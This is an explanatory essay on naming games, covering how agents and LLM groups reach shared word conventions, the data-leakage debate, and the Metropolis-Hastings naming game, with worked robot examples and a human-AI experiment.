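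Suppose three delivery robots have no name for a certain kind of trolley. Robot A invents "mipu", robot C invents "bova", and each sends its word to robot B, which now has both. When A sends "mipu" again, B already has the word, so it deletes "bova". B then sends "mipu" to C twice. C adds the word the first time and deletes "bova" the second, so all three agree without any robot being in charge. If any agent can meet any other, the time to reach agreement grows as N^(3/2) for N agents, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), so a group ten times as large takes about 32 times as long.

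Language models can play such games too. *Microscopic dynamics* cites experiments by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which groups of models reached shared conventions, and others in which models agreed only below a certain group size. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that converged were two to 28 times faster than the classical game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions.

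Researchers dispute whether this counts as forming a convention. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the results of Ashery's team could equally come from what the models had learned in training. They also pointed out that deleting the other words after a match in itself makes further matches more likely. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answered that this rule is a standard part of the game. It also stressed that groups favoured certain words even when single agents had shown no preference at the start, and that small committed minorities could overturn an established word. These effects are harder to explain by a model's memory of one answer. But copies of one model may share preferences that robots with empty word lists lack, which could account for much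 of the speed.

The classical game also takes it for granted that the agents have the same object in mind and sort objects in the same way. Two robots may agree on "mipu" while one uses it for trolleys and the other for anything on wheels. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, designed a game in which agents form their categories and names together. Both agents look at the same object, each with its own sensors, and know that they are doing so. The speaker picks a name at random, favouring names that fit its own internal state. The listener, whose internal state is z, accepts the new name with probability

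r = min(1, P(z | new name) / P(z | current name)).

Here P(z | name) is how probable the listener's internal state would be if the object had that name. After going through all the objects, the listener updates what it associates with each name, and the two swap roles. Neither receives a reward or a correction.

Suppose robot A has a colour camera, robot B has a depth sensor, and both face a trolley that B currently calls "bova". The probability of B's internal state is 0.5 under "bova" and 0.2 under "mipu". If A proposes "mipu", B accepts with probability r = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. B draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.3, and switches to "mipu" because 0.3 is below 0.4. If A later proposes "bova", the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so r is capped at 1 and B is certain to switch back.

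Accepting a worse name some of the time lets A's evidence influence B's choice. Suppose both names are equally common beforehand and A's probabilities are 0.6 for "mipu" and 0.2 for "bova". A then proposes "mipu" 75% of the time. When B is using "bova", it accepts 40% of these proposals, so it switches in 0.75 × 0.4 = 30% of exchanges. When B is using "mipu", it switches back whenever A proposes "bova", which is 25% of exchanges. In the long run, B uses "mipu" 0.30/0.55, or about 55%, of the time. An observer with access to both robots would multiply their probabilities, getting 0.12 for "mipu" and 0.10 for "bova", and would also give "mipu" 55%, but B reaches this figure without receiving A's internal state.

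Taniguchi and colleagues proved that this holds in general, including while the agents revise their categories. The game is a form of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a probability distribution that is hard to compute directly. In tests on handwritten digits and photographs of fruit, two agents formed categories and shared names about as well as a single system with access to both agents' data.

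People seem to accept names in a similar way. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, had 69 participants play online with a computer agent, each side having only part of the information about the objects. The participants' decisions were close to the probabilities that the acceptance rule predicts. An agent that followed the rule ended up with names that fitted the combined information better than those of an agent that rejected every proposal. The researchers found no significant difference between following the rule and accepting every proposal, so the experiment supports taking the other side's proposals into account but leaves open whether the rule itself adds anything.

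Later work extends these games to richer messages and larger groups. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), agents with different visual systems propose whole captions, and the listener decides from its own view of the image whether to learn from the proposal or keep its own caption. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that its model of evolving conventions scales to large populations and detailed images.

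Two robots can still agree on a bad category. If one uses a colour camera and the other a depth sensor, and both confuse trolleys with wheelchairs, they will share one name for the two objects. A technician who hasn't played the game with them also won't know what "mipu" means when it appears in the log.
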